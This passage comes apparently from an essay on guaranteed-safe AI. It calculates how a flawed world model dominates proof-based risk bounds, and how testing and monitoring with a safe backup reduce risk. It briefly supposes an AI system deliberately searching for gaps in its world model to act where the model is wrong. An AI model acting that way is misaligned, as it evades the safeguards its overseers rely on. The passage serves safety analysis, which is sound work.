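- If the world model is right, the proof limits the chance of serious harm to 1 in a million.
- There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way.
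- If it is wrong, the chance of serious harm is 10%.

The total chance of harm is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00000099 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

That is about 1 in 1,000, or a thousand times the figure in the proof. The second term, the 1% multiplied by the 10%, accounts for 99.9% of it. The table shows what happens if something changes:

| Change | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 1,000 |
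| No proof, and a 1% chance of harm even if the model is right | about 1 in 90 |
| A better proof, with a limit of 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The model passes tests that would expose 90% of wrong models | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A monitor prevents 90% of the harm from a wrong model | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Both the tests and the monitor | about 1 in 90,000 |

The proof in this example is valuable, because without it the risk would be about eleven times as high. But making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely reduce the risk further. The chance that the model is wrong would have to fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000 before the original limit of 1 in a million accounted for even half of the total risk. Engineers might justify that much confidence in a model of a logic gate, but it is hard to see how anyone could for a model of a city.

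Testing lowers the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Of 10,000 such models, 100 would be wrong, and the tests would expose 90 of them. That would leave 10 wrong models among 9,910, or about 0.1%. Monitoring lowers the 10% by stopping the system before an error in the model does damage. ARIA planned to combine proof with testing in its cybersecurity projects. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes eight-week rounds of work, with an independent team attacking the results of each.

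The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the monitor works just as well on errors the tests missed. Designers who overlooked a danger may have left it out of both the tests and the monitor. The 1% could also be far too low if the AI system searches for gaps. If its search raised the chance of acting on a wrong part of the model to 50%, the total risk would be about 1 in 20, even though the proof had not changed.

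A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely turn off the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup. With a DNA synthesizer, the monitor would have to detect the error before anyone releases the product, because a backup controller could not undo the release of a virus.
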